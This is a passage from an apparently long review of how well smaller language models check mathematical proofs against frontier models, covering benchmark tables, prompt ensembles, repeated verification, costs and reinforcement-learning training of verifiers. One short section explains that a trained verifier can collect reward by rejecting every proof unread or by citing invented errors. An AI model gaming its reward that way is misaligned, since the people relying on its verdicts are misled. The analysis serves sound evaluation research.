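| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
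| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The two smaller models come last, 17 to 19 points behind the leaders when the scoring counts their reasons. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, finished ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, so this gap isn't evidence that a verifier has to be a closed commercial model. The three open-weight models are large, though, so they don't help someone who needs a small one.

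Surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts are almost indistinguishable from those of GPT-OSS-120B. Opus accepts nearly every valid proof and more than 60% of the flawed ones. Checking the reasons for those verdicts as well lowers Opus's balanced F1 by 3.4 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 7.1, so Opus more often identifies the real error when it rejects a proof. Paying for Opus here would therefore help slightly with repairing a proof, but not with getting a verdict alone.

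The smaller models' errors are again mostly false acceptances. Kong and colleagues give counts for two of the verifiers. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 flawed proofs and rejected 17 valid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In total, the smaller model made 268 mistakes and the frontier model made 207, a smaller gap than in false acceptances alone.

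### What a reference solution changes

All the comparisons so far gave the verifier only the problem and the proof. A verifier that also has a reference solution can compare the proof with it instead of working everything out itself, and a smaller model might do that as well as a large one.

The table gives the full results of the 2025 ProofBench test by Ma and colleagues, as mean grading errors in points out of 7.

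| Verifier | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme narrowed the gap between the models much more than a reference solution alone did. The reference solution hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, which fell further behind o3, from 1.16 points to 1.41. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made every model except o3 grade slightly worse.

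The marking scheme for one ProofBench problem suggests why having a scheme helps so much. The problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The reference solution simplifies the problem, uses a counting argument to show that two related polynomials are missing the same term, deduces that a third polynomial is missing two consecutive terms, and then proves that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct. A solution that stops after the counting argument can earn at most 3 points, even if everything in it is true. A verifier without the marking scheme has to work out for itself how much of the proof is missing.

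The errors that Ma and colleagues found in o3's grades fit this explanation. Without any help, o3 overgraded proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. With a reference solution and marking scheme, it graded proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points higher than it had without them. Without that help, it had misjudged how close both weak and strong proofs were to being complete.

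Ma and colleagues found that o3 graded less accurately with a newly generated marking scheme than with the one the human graders had used, even when the same model wrote the new scheme from the same prompt. A user who writes a new marking scheme should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the table shows.

### Cheap verifiers with a reference solution

The most favourable result for cheap verifiers comes from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026). The study compared three inexpensive open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Every verifier received the problem, the proof and a reference solution, but not the problem's marking scheme. Each scored the proofs 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

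Human graders had passed 57 of the 200 proofs and failed the other 143. The numbers of mistakes in the table are derived from the published scores. The costs are what Grayzel paid in May 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

| Verifier | Agreement with human verdicts | Failing proofs accepted (of 143) | Passing proofs rejected (of 57) | Cost of 200 verdicts |
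|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 20 | 5 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 16 | 12 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 25 | 4 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | 29 | 3 | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | 26 | 6 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 36 | 5 | $0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B did as well as Opus, and checking 1,000 proofs with it would cost about $1.60, compared with $162 for Opus. It also accepted fewer failing proofs than either frontier model, although cheap models usually accept more. Gemma-4-31B, the smallest of the three cheap models by published size, was still clearly behind.

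Grayzel claims that GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to be more than 5 points worse than Opus. The sample is too small to show that it is better. On the run in the table, the 90% confidence interval for the difference goes from 2 points worse to 6 points better. That was the best of GPT-OSS-120B's four runs, in which agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Using the average of the four runs, the interval goes from 4.3 points worse to 3.4 points better, which only just supports the claim. Grayzel ran each frontier model only once, so their scores may be unusually high or low.

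The ranking of the cheap models also depends on the benchmark. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of the three, with 87.3% agreement, and Gemma-4-31B was the worst, with 80.1%. On ProofBench, Gemma-4-31B ranked above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rejected 39% of the passing proofs there, compared with 19% on IMO-GradingBench.

A verifier that can only give scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7 must round a nearly complete proof that deserves a 4 or 5 down to 1 or up to a pass. For partial credit, the frontier models ranked the 200 proofs somewhat more like the humans did, though this advantage may also be due to chance, because the sample is small. The newer models in the comparison could also have trained on the graded proofs in IMO-GradingBench. GPT-OSS-120B can't have, because it came out three months before the benchmark.

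### Does the reference solution explain the result?

Grayzel contrasts this result with the gap that Naik and colleagues found, and suggests that a reference solution leaves the verifier less to work out. The two studies are comparable in that both used GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and IMO-GradingBench. But Grayzel didn't run the verifiers without the reference solution, and the studies differ in other ways that also favour the smaller models.

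Reasoning effort is probably the most important of these. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, it agreed with the human graders 84% of the time at that setting and 72% at the lowest. Rejecting every proof would have scored 68.5%, so the model was barely useful at the lowest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from high effort, although it produced about four times as much reasoning at four times the cost. A comparison at low effort will therefore make GPT-OSS-120B look much less accurate than it can be, and one at high effort will make Gemini look more expensive than it needs to be.

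Grayzel also counted proofs with 6 points as valid, which favours lenient verifiers, while Naik and colleagues required all 7 in their main results.

In an October 2026 study, Ospanov and colleagues tested the effect of reference solutions more directly by having models grade the same 48 solutions with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. When they used the most common grade from 16 runs, the extra material raised kappa by an average of only 0.06, a relative improvement of 24% from a low base. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the extra material, so a reference solution seems to help only a verifier that can follow it and relate it to a proof that may take a different route. DeepSeek-R1's results on ProofBench also suggest this. A reference solution may well have let the stronger cheap models of 2026 catch up in Grayzel's test, but we can't assume it would do the same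 for every small model.

Even with a reference solution and marking scheme, the four models that Ospanov and colleagues compared most closely fell well short of the human experts' kappa of 0.76. On a single run with one standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.59, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B 0.33 and Kimi-K2.5 0.20, so a cheap model again scored higher than a frontier one. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded too harshly, giving 0.69 points too few on average, while the others gave between 1.35 and 2.24 too many. Grayzel measured almost the same harshness in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.79 points, on different proofs and with a different prompt. The harshness therefore seems to be a lasting trait of the model, and it is an advantage wherever other verifiers are too generous.

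These low scores are compatible with Grayzel's because Ospanov and colleagues asked for a grade from 0 to 7, which is a much finer judgement than pass or fail. A verifier that gives 2 points to a proof worth 4 has graded it badly but would still be right to fail it.

### One smaller model in three tests

Three of the studies ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort, so its results can be used to compare the tests themselves. The table compares it with a leading frontier model from each study. The IMO-GradingBench figures are from Grayzel's sample of 200, with 6 points counting as valid.

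| Test | Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench, with reference solution | GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 14% | 88.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 17% | 87.7% |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 20% | 83.9% |
| | GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 89.7% |
| VerifierBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 61% | 67.0% |
| | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 79% | 27% | 76.1% |

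The model accepts about nine in ten valid proofs on every test, but the share of flawed proofs it accepts ranges from one in seven on IMO-GradingBench to three in five (61%) on VerifierBench. The mathematics in VerifierBench is more advanced, and Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that are hard to judge, so the model would probably accept a smaller share of flawed proofs at ordinary university level.

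A model's score also depends on whether it is judging single steps or whole solutions. On Hard2Verify, one incorrect step fails the whole solution, so a lenient model can reject a flawed proof even if it misses most of the incorrect steps. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 62% of the incorrect steps but rejected 80% of the flawed solutions.

The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy is 66.0%, one point below GPT-OSS-120B's, but its balanced F1 is 11 points higher.

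Finally, the frontier models differ between studies. Naik and colleagues compared smaller models with GPT-5.2. By July 2026, Kong and colleagues could test GPT-5.5, which scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.2 in balanced F1 on the same proofs. The newer of their two smaller models, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from August 2025. However, the newer model has less than a third of the parameters, and the way the proofs were selected put it at a disadvantage.

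## Why do checkers miss errors, and can prompting or repetition fix it?

Weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting flawed proofs. Most verifiers write a short review before giving a verdict, and these reviews show where the checking went wrong.

### How a flawed proof gets through

Sometimes the verifier repeats the bad step. Naik and colleagues describe a case where GPT-OSS-120B checked an olympiad proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. (A simple error of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. Subtracting 0 < 5 from 1 < 2 gives 1 < −3, which is false.) With the IMOBench prompt, which gives almost no guidance, the model repeated the invalid reasoning in its review and approved the proof. With a prompt that told it to list the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows, it caught the error.

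The verifier may also repair the proof without mentioning it. In another example, the proof left out part of a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and passed the proof. Both failures were common in all the models that Naik and colleagues examined.

Verifiers also accept general claims that a proof establishes only in one case. Pandit and colleagues found this in reviews by Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to show that two polynomials were identical, but showed only that they were equal at a single point. That isn't enough, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 had to deal with every number that is not an even integer, but covered only those equal to an odd integer plus a fraction of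 at least 2/3, which leaves out 2.1, for example. Seed-OSS-36B accepted that step too.

In both solutions the error is an omission, so a verifier that checks only what is written may miss it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) found the same weakness in a cheap verifier used to check that solutions were complete. The paper examined 17 solutions on which this verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The cheap verifier was wrong about 13 of them, and in 10 of those cases it had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

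A verifier that gives a mark instead of a verdict can detect a fatal error and still mark generously. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, language models grade a proof like a "bag of valid mathematical statements", giving credit for each true one. In one example, the proof needed to assume that a graph is connected, meaning that a path along its edges joins any two points. A human expert gave proofs without this assumption 0.5 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9, praised its structure and ignored the gap.

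### Too lenient or too strict

Making a verifier stricter to avoid these failures may cause it to reject valid proofs. On VerifierBench, the small Intern-S2-Preview-35B erred mostly by accepting flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected almost as many valid proofs as it accepted flawed ones. Kong and colleagues grouped each model's wrongly accepted proofs by the type of error it had missed.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
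|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations) | 74 | 152 |
| Structure (unfinished arguments, wrong references to earlier steps) | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy (proving the wrong thing, misreading the problem) | 11 | 34 |
| Assumptions (unsupported premises, misapplied theorems) | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **112** | **251** |

The two models miss much the same mix of errors, but the smaller one misses at least twice as many of every named type. The smaller model seems to check everything less closely, or to apply a lower standard, rather than to have one particular gap in its mathematics.

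GPT-5.5-xhigh makes the opposite mistake. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, it was too strict, treating a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The smaller model was too strict in only 12 of its 17 false rejections and misinterpreted something in the other five.

A stricter prompt can therefore reduce false acceptances without making the verifier any better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. The GIMO prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, but it also made models reject many valid proofs. A prompt is useful only if it reduces one kind of mistake by more than it increases the other.

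A prompt that helps one model find errors may not help another. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to locate errors, having them mark every step helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's balanced F1 from 45.2 to 33.6. Stronger models generally gained most, perhaps because looking closely at each step helps only if the model can judge a single step well.

### A search for prompts that find errors

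Naik and colleagues wanted to know whether smaller models are unable to see the errors they miss or only need better instructions. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 60 valid and 140 flawed. The benchmark gives each proof a grade but doesn't record where the error is, so they had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each flawed proof using the reference solution and marking scheme. They inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions themselves.

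They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The agent tested a set of prompts on the flawed proofs, revised them and tested again. It aimed for a set in which at least one prompt for every flawed proof led the model to the right error. Rejecting a proof without identifying that error did not count. A separate call to GPT-OSS-120B, at high reasoning effort, checked whether the error the model reported matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

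The search ended with 12 prompts, including the original IMOBench prompt. "Extreme Skeptic" has the model start by assuming the proof is invalid. "False Lemma Verifier" has it look for a small counterexample to every lemma in the proof. Because models tend to repair proofs silently, "Proof Repair" has the model try to fix the proof and treat the original as invalid if anything has to change.

With these 12 prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in all but 3 of the 140 flawed proofs. (The paper's introduction says all but 5.) No single prompt came close. With Extreme Skeptic, the strictest, the model found the right error in 108. Results also varied widely between prompts. For example, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier disagreed on 51% of the problems.

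### Do smaller models already have the ability?

Naik and colleagues conclude that smaller models can already find the errors, but that ordinary prompts don't reliably bring this ability out. The search supports a weaker claim, because it measures *coverage*, the share of flawed proofs on which at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A user checking a new proof doesn't know which attempt that will be. If the model reports an error with one prompt and none with the other eleven, the user still has to decide whether that error is real.

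A verifier that rejected a proof whenever any prompt objected would reject too many valid proofs. If each of 12 prompts wrongly rejected 10% of valid proofs, and these mistakes were independent, at least one prompt would object to 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of valid proofs. The real prompts can be stricter, and on the full IMO-GradingBench the worst of them made GPT-OSS-120B reject 37.3% of valid proofs. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts are too strict to serve as general-purpose judges.

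The coverage figure is also biased upward because the agent revised the prompts using the same 140 proofs on which coverage was measured. It had instructions to avoid hints about particular proofs, but some prompts seem to contain them. The False Lemma Verifier prompt, for example, includes a warning about claims on the sizes of the pieces left after removing an edge from a tree (a connected graph with no cycles). The warning seems to be based on a proof the agent had just seen.

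The same prompts gave mixed results on other models. GPT-OSS-20B found an error in 137 of the 140 proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B did so in only 90. About 85% of these errors matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions, so GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified roughly 117 errors. Qwen3.5-35B correctly identified roughly 76, a little over half of the total, even with 12 tailored prompts. This is good evidence that the GPT-OSS models can find many errors they normally miss, but much weaker evidence that smaller models in general can.

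### From twelve error-finders to one verdict

To turn the error-finding prompts into a usable verifier, Naik and colleagues ran a second search. This time Claude Code tried to maximise balanced accuracy on all 200 proofs, so rejecting valid proofs lowered the score. It could change both the prompts and the rule for combining their verdicts. After 30 rounds it had found several combinations that let GPT-OSS-120B match GPT-5.2 at high effort, the best model on those proofs. Naik and colleagues then compared the leading combinations on another 400 proofs and kept the best.

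The result is a *prompt ensemble*, a set of differently worded checks whose verdicts go to a vote. It makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, which asks for a score out of 7 and accepts only a 7. The other seven calls use one specialised prompt each:

- one looks for the first invalid step
- one plays a sceptical professor
- one compares what the proof shows with what the problem asks
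- one lists every claim and sorts the doubtful ones into fatal and minor
- one checks the conditions of every theorem the proof uses
- two apply standards that depend on the branch of mathematics.

Most of these are milder than the error-finding prompts. The sceptical professor, for instance, has instructions to ignore nitpicks and accept small gaps that are trivial to fill.

The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so five rejections are enough to reject it. The five runs of the general prompt can reject a proof without any of the specialised prompts if all five reject it. If all five accept it, the ensemble still rejects the proof when at least five of the seven specialised prompts reject it.

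### What the ensemble gained

Naik and colleagues report that, compared with the best of the three ordinary prompts for each smaller model, the ensemble brought gains of up to 9.1% in balanced accuracy and 15.9% in self-consistency. The most striking gains were for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, where balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The accuracy gain of 9.7 points is slightly more than the stated maximum. In a batch of 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, it would mean about 30 mistakes instead of 49. The ensemble put Qwen3.5-35B ahead of both frontier models in balanced accuracy on ProofBench and level with them on ProofArena.

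These two collections are the best test of the method, because the 200 proofs used to write the prompts all came from IMO-GradingBench. The method may still have used some of their proofs, since Naik and colleagues don't say where the other 400 proofs came from. But choosing among a few finished combinations leaves much less room for overfitting than rewriting prompts 30 times. The improvement on ProofBench is probably real, and it also appeared in a model that wasn't used in the search.

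The claim that smaller models now match frontier models is less secure. The smaller models had 12 calls with purpose-built prompts, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had ordinary prompts. Naik and colleagues didn't run the ensemble on the frontier models, and it might have helped them too. The comparison shows whether a smaller model with an ensemble can replace a frontier model used in the ordinary way, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good at checking proofs.

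The remaining gap is clearest in false acceptances. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5%. The paper describes 14% as "well below" GPT-5.2's figure, but it is higher.

However, the ensemble rejected only 14% of valid proofs, the lowest rate of any verifier in that comparison. GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble might therefore suit someone who wants to lose as few valid proofs as possible, while GPT-5.2 is better for finding a rare valid proof among many bad ones.

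### Is it the prompts or the repetition?

Twelve calls might beat one simply because there are more of them. Naik and colleagues tested this with two alternatives, using Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once did about as well as an ordinary prompt, so listing everything to look for isn't enough. The model seems to need separate attempts, each with a narrow task.

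They also ran the best single prompt 12 times and took a vote. They picked the voting threshold after seeing the results, which gave this version an advantage, but it still scored lower than the ensemble on both balanced accuracy and self-consistency.

Repeating one prompt does little for consistency because verdicts on doubtful proofs stay unpredictable. If a model accepts a clearly good proof 90% of the time, a vote that needs 8 acceptances out of 12 will pass it 99.6% of the time. But if the model accepts a doubtful proof two-thirds of the time, the same vote will pass it 63% of the time, which is no more predictable than a single call. Using different prompts can help because a proof that is doubtful under one prompt may be clear under another.

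Majority voting with a single prompt also can't help a model catch an error it usually misses. Suppose a verifier has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw on each run. A majority of five runs will reject the proof only 16% of the time, which is worse than running the verifier once. Rejecting the proof if *any* of the five runs objects would catch the flaw 83% of the time.

### Rejecting a proof on one objection

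*Pessimistic verification* accepts a proof only if every check accepts it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Adding more runs kept improving performance under the pessimistic rule but hardly changed it under majority voting. The rule is now in regular use. For example, *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-luna to score a prover's solutions. The model reviewed each one eight times with a reference solution, and a single substantive objection was enough to fail a solution.

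Kong and colleagues measured what eight passes add to a version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B that they had trained to check proofs. A single pass accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of flawed ones. If the passes made independent mistakes, requiring all eight to accept would give

> valid proofs accepted = 0.814⁸ ≈ 19%
>
> flawed proofs accepted = 0.23⁸ ≈ 0.0008%

The verifier would then let almost no flawed proofs through, but it would reject four out of five valid ones. The measured rates with eight passes were 79.4% and 15.0%. Both are close to the single-pass rates, so the passes mostly make the same mistakes on the same proofs.

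A simple model fits these numbers well. Suppose the verifier always misses the error in 15% of flawed proofs, and catches the error in each of the others about nine times in ten. One pass will then accept about 23% of flawed proofs, and eight passes will accept almost exactly 15%. Repetition removes the mistakes due to chance, but not those due to errors the verifier always misses. Similarly, about a fifth of the valid proofs seem to draw an objection on nearly every pass, so extra passes will wrongly reject few more of them.

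The sample had only 94 proofs. The percentages are consistent with 34 valid proofs and 60 flawed ones. If so, eight passes caught about five more flawed proofs than one pass did and wrongly rejected less than one additional valid proof.

Frontier models also miss errors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 at high effort judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not fix this, and neither did providing a reference solution.

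A different way of checking may find errors that repeated checks miss. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with one agent proposing errors and another testing whether they were real. Liu works with the team that built OSVerify and chose the example to illustrate it, so it isn't a fair test.

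### Are the objections any good?

Pessimistic verification rejects a proof if any check raises an objection, so it works only if most objections are sound. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that the benchmark labelled valid but their verifiers had rejected. They used a more refined version of the method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

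| Verifier | Rejections examined | Found a critical error | Found a minor error | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's apparent mistakes were critical errors that the human graders had missed. Almost all of the objections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, were baseless. Running more checks with a model like GPT-5-mini therefore mostly adds real criticism, while running more with Qwen3-30B-A3B also adds many invented errors. Huang and colleagues designed the method and judged the objections themselves, so they may have been lenient, but that is unlikely to explain why they found 4 nonsensical objections from GPT-5-mini and 18 from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

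Smaller models may need more than better instructions. Strict checking led at least one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2025, to raise objections it couldn't support. Naik and colleagues avoided some of this by rejecting a proof only when five of 12 checks objected, instead of one. This makes the verifier less likely to reject a proof over unfounded objections, but more likely to ignore a single check that has found a real error.

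A veto also makes software faults more harmful. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models reviewed each proof. In one review, the call to Claude failed with a technical error, and the software recorded the failure as a rejection, with nothing to distinguish it from the other two models' rejections. Those two were genuine, so the outcome was right. But if 1% of calls fail in this way, a system that requires eight acceptances will reject about 8% of valid proofs because of failed calls alone.

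### Longer reasoning or more votes?

Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps models check proofs, while majority voting barely helps. When marking individual steps, GPT-OSS-20B improved from a balanced F1 of 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. GPT-5 also improved, by about 12% relative to its low-effort score. Running GPT-OSS-20B between 4 and 16 times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step was hardly better than a single run. They suggest that because each step of a proof depends on the ones before it, thinking for longer helps more than making several quick judgements.

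This result is compatible with the ensemble's success because the two studies tested different things. Pandit and colleagues repeated one prompt, and Naik and colleagues also found that repeating one prompt was worse than using several. The voting rule also matters, because a majority vote follows the model's usual answer, and weak verifiers usually judge a step correct. The other two rules counteract this leniency. The ensemble can reject a proof even when fewer than half of the calls object, and pessimistic verification needs only one objection.

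Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader as an alternative to single and repeated grading for models whose grades are unstable. It uses a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among several options based on the results so far.

On a subset of 400 proofs, Naik and colleagues found that the prompt ensemble improved the smaller models even at high reasoning effort. For most of these models, the ensemble without high effort also beat high effort without the ensemble. GPT-OSS-120B, the model for which Claude Code had written the prompts, was an exception. Its balanced accuracy was higher with a single prompt at high effort than with the 12-call ensemble without high effort, so for this model it makes sense to raise the effort setting before building an ensemble.

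More effort eventually stops helping. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 had a balanced F1 of 76.0 at both its "high" and "xhigh" settings.

### What do twelve small calls cost?

An ensemble of small models is worthwhile only if it costs less than one call to a frontier model. In May 2026, Grayzel paid $0.0016 per verdict for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, so an ensemble of 12 calls would cost roughly 2 cents per proof. One call cost 3.5 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro at default effort, 14 cents with Gemini at high effort and 16 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. The ensemble would cost about an eighth as much as Opus, but more than half as much as Gemini at default effort.

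This estimate could be off by a fair amount in either direction. Grayzel's prompts included a reference solution, which makes each call longer. The ensemble would be cheaper at a lower effort setting. Some specialised prompts may also produce longer answers than a simple request for a grade.

Huang and colleagues measured costs directly for two cheaper models. Their "Progressive" method checks smaller and smaller parts of the proof, using at most seven calls.

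| Verifier | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One call | 52 | $0.0013 |
| | 12 calls, all must accept | 77 | $0.0175 |
| | Progressive | 79 | $0.0049 |
| GPT-5-mini | One call | 78 | $0.0060 |
| | 12 calls, all must accept | 87 | $0.0714 |
| | Progressive | 85 | $0.0143 |

Twelve calls to Qwen3-30B-A3B cost almost three times as much as one call to GPT-5-mini and did no better. With the progressive method, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched a single GPT-5-mini call at a slightly lower price. But the method also improved GPT-5-mini, which then beat the smaller model's best result at 1.4 cents per proof.

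The cost also depends on how many of the proofs are bad. A pessimistic verifier can stop at the first objection, so an obviously bad proof may need only one call, while a valid proof always needs all 12. If most submissions are bad, running the checks one after another will cost much less than running them all at once, though each valid proof will take longer.

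## Can training make a smaller checker as good as a frontier model?

Several groups have trained models of 4 to 35 billion parameters specifically to check proofs. The best of these small verifiers match or beat frontier models from the same period on proofs like those in their training data, but the advantage shrinks on unfamiliar proofs. In one experiment, training seems to have changed what the verifier flags as an error without making it better at mathematics.

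### Rewarding the right verdict

The usual method is to train the verifier with reinforcement learning. Experts label a few thousand proofs as valid or flawed. The verifier writes several reviews of each proof, and a program gives a review 1 point if its verdict matches the expert's label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the verifier more likely to write reviews like those that scored above average.

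A verifier can earn this reward without finding any real errors. If 60% of the training proofs are flawed, rejecting every proof unread earns an average of 0.6 points per proof. Rejecting a flawed proof also earns the full point whether the reported error is real or made up, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies as a serious weakness.

Training a model only to *solve* problems doesn't seem to produce a verifier, though it would avoid the need for expert labels. In *LeanPRM* (2026), such training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's final-answer accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a proof checker, the trained model stayed within a point of the original on the paper's own benchmark and did worse on every outside benchmark.

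### Building a verifier in stages

The strongest result for a small trained verifier comes from Kong and colleagues. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as an automatic grader for ProverBench, their set of 245 university-level proof problems. They tested each version on 94 VerifierBench proofs held out of the training data, and scored only the verdicts.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1 |
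|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for sound reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| … plus harder annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| … plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| … plus eight passes per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
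| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

Training with a verdict-only reward made the verifier much stricter but only somewhat better. In this sample of about 34 valid and 60 flawed proofs, it caught about nine more flawed proofs and wrongly rejected about four more valid ones.

**Reward for sound reasons.** Kong and colleagues then restarted training with a different reward. GPT-OSS-120B compared each review with the expert's notes on the VerifierBench scale, so rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reasons earned only half a point. This reduces the reward for guessing. If 60% of the proofs are flawed, rejecting every proof now earns an average of 0.3 points per proof, less than the 0.4 for accepting every proof. The resulting verifier caught about three more flawed proofs than the one trained with the verdict-only reward, and accepted about as many valid ones.

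The next step added harder proofs to the training data. Other models wrote more proofs of the ProverBench problems, and experts annotated the ones on which repeated verdicts had disagreed. With the original benchmark labels, this gave about 2,000 annotated proofs. Most of the difficult ones were flawed, so training on them biased the verifier toward finding flaws. It caught more errors, but it now rejected 43% of valid proofs, and its balanced F1 fell back to 66.4.

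To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had the original provers revise their flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the revisions, and about 1,200 that passed went into the training data as valid proofs. This step helped most. The share of valid proofs accepted rose by almost 25 points, while the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by less than three. Repaired proofs may make especially good examples because each closely matches a flawed one, so a verifier can't tell the two apart by topic or layout and has to check the step that changed.

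**Eight passes.** The final system adds pessimistic verification with eight passes, which raised balanced F1 by another three points.

Training the small verifier still required larger models. GPT-OSS-120B scored its reviews, and frontier models checked the repaired proofs. A team that trains a verifier this way pays for frontier models only during training, not for every proof it checks later.

### Is the comparison with GPT-5.5 fair?

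The trained system had eight passes, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently had only one, with scores averaged over four responses. This sounds like a large advantage, but the extra passes don't explain the lead. With a single pass, the trained verifier already scored 79.1. Requiring eight acceptances can't make GPT-5.5 accept more valid proofs than it does in one pass, so its TPR would stay at 63.2% at best. Even if it then caught every flawed proof, its balanced F1 would be

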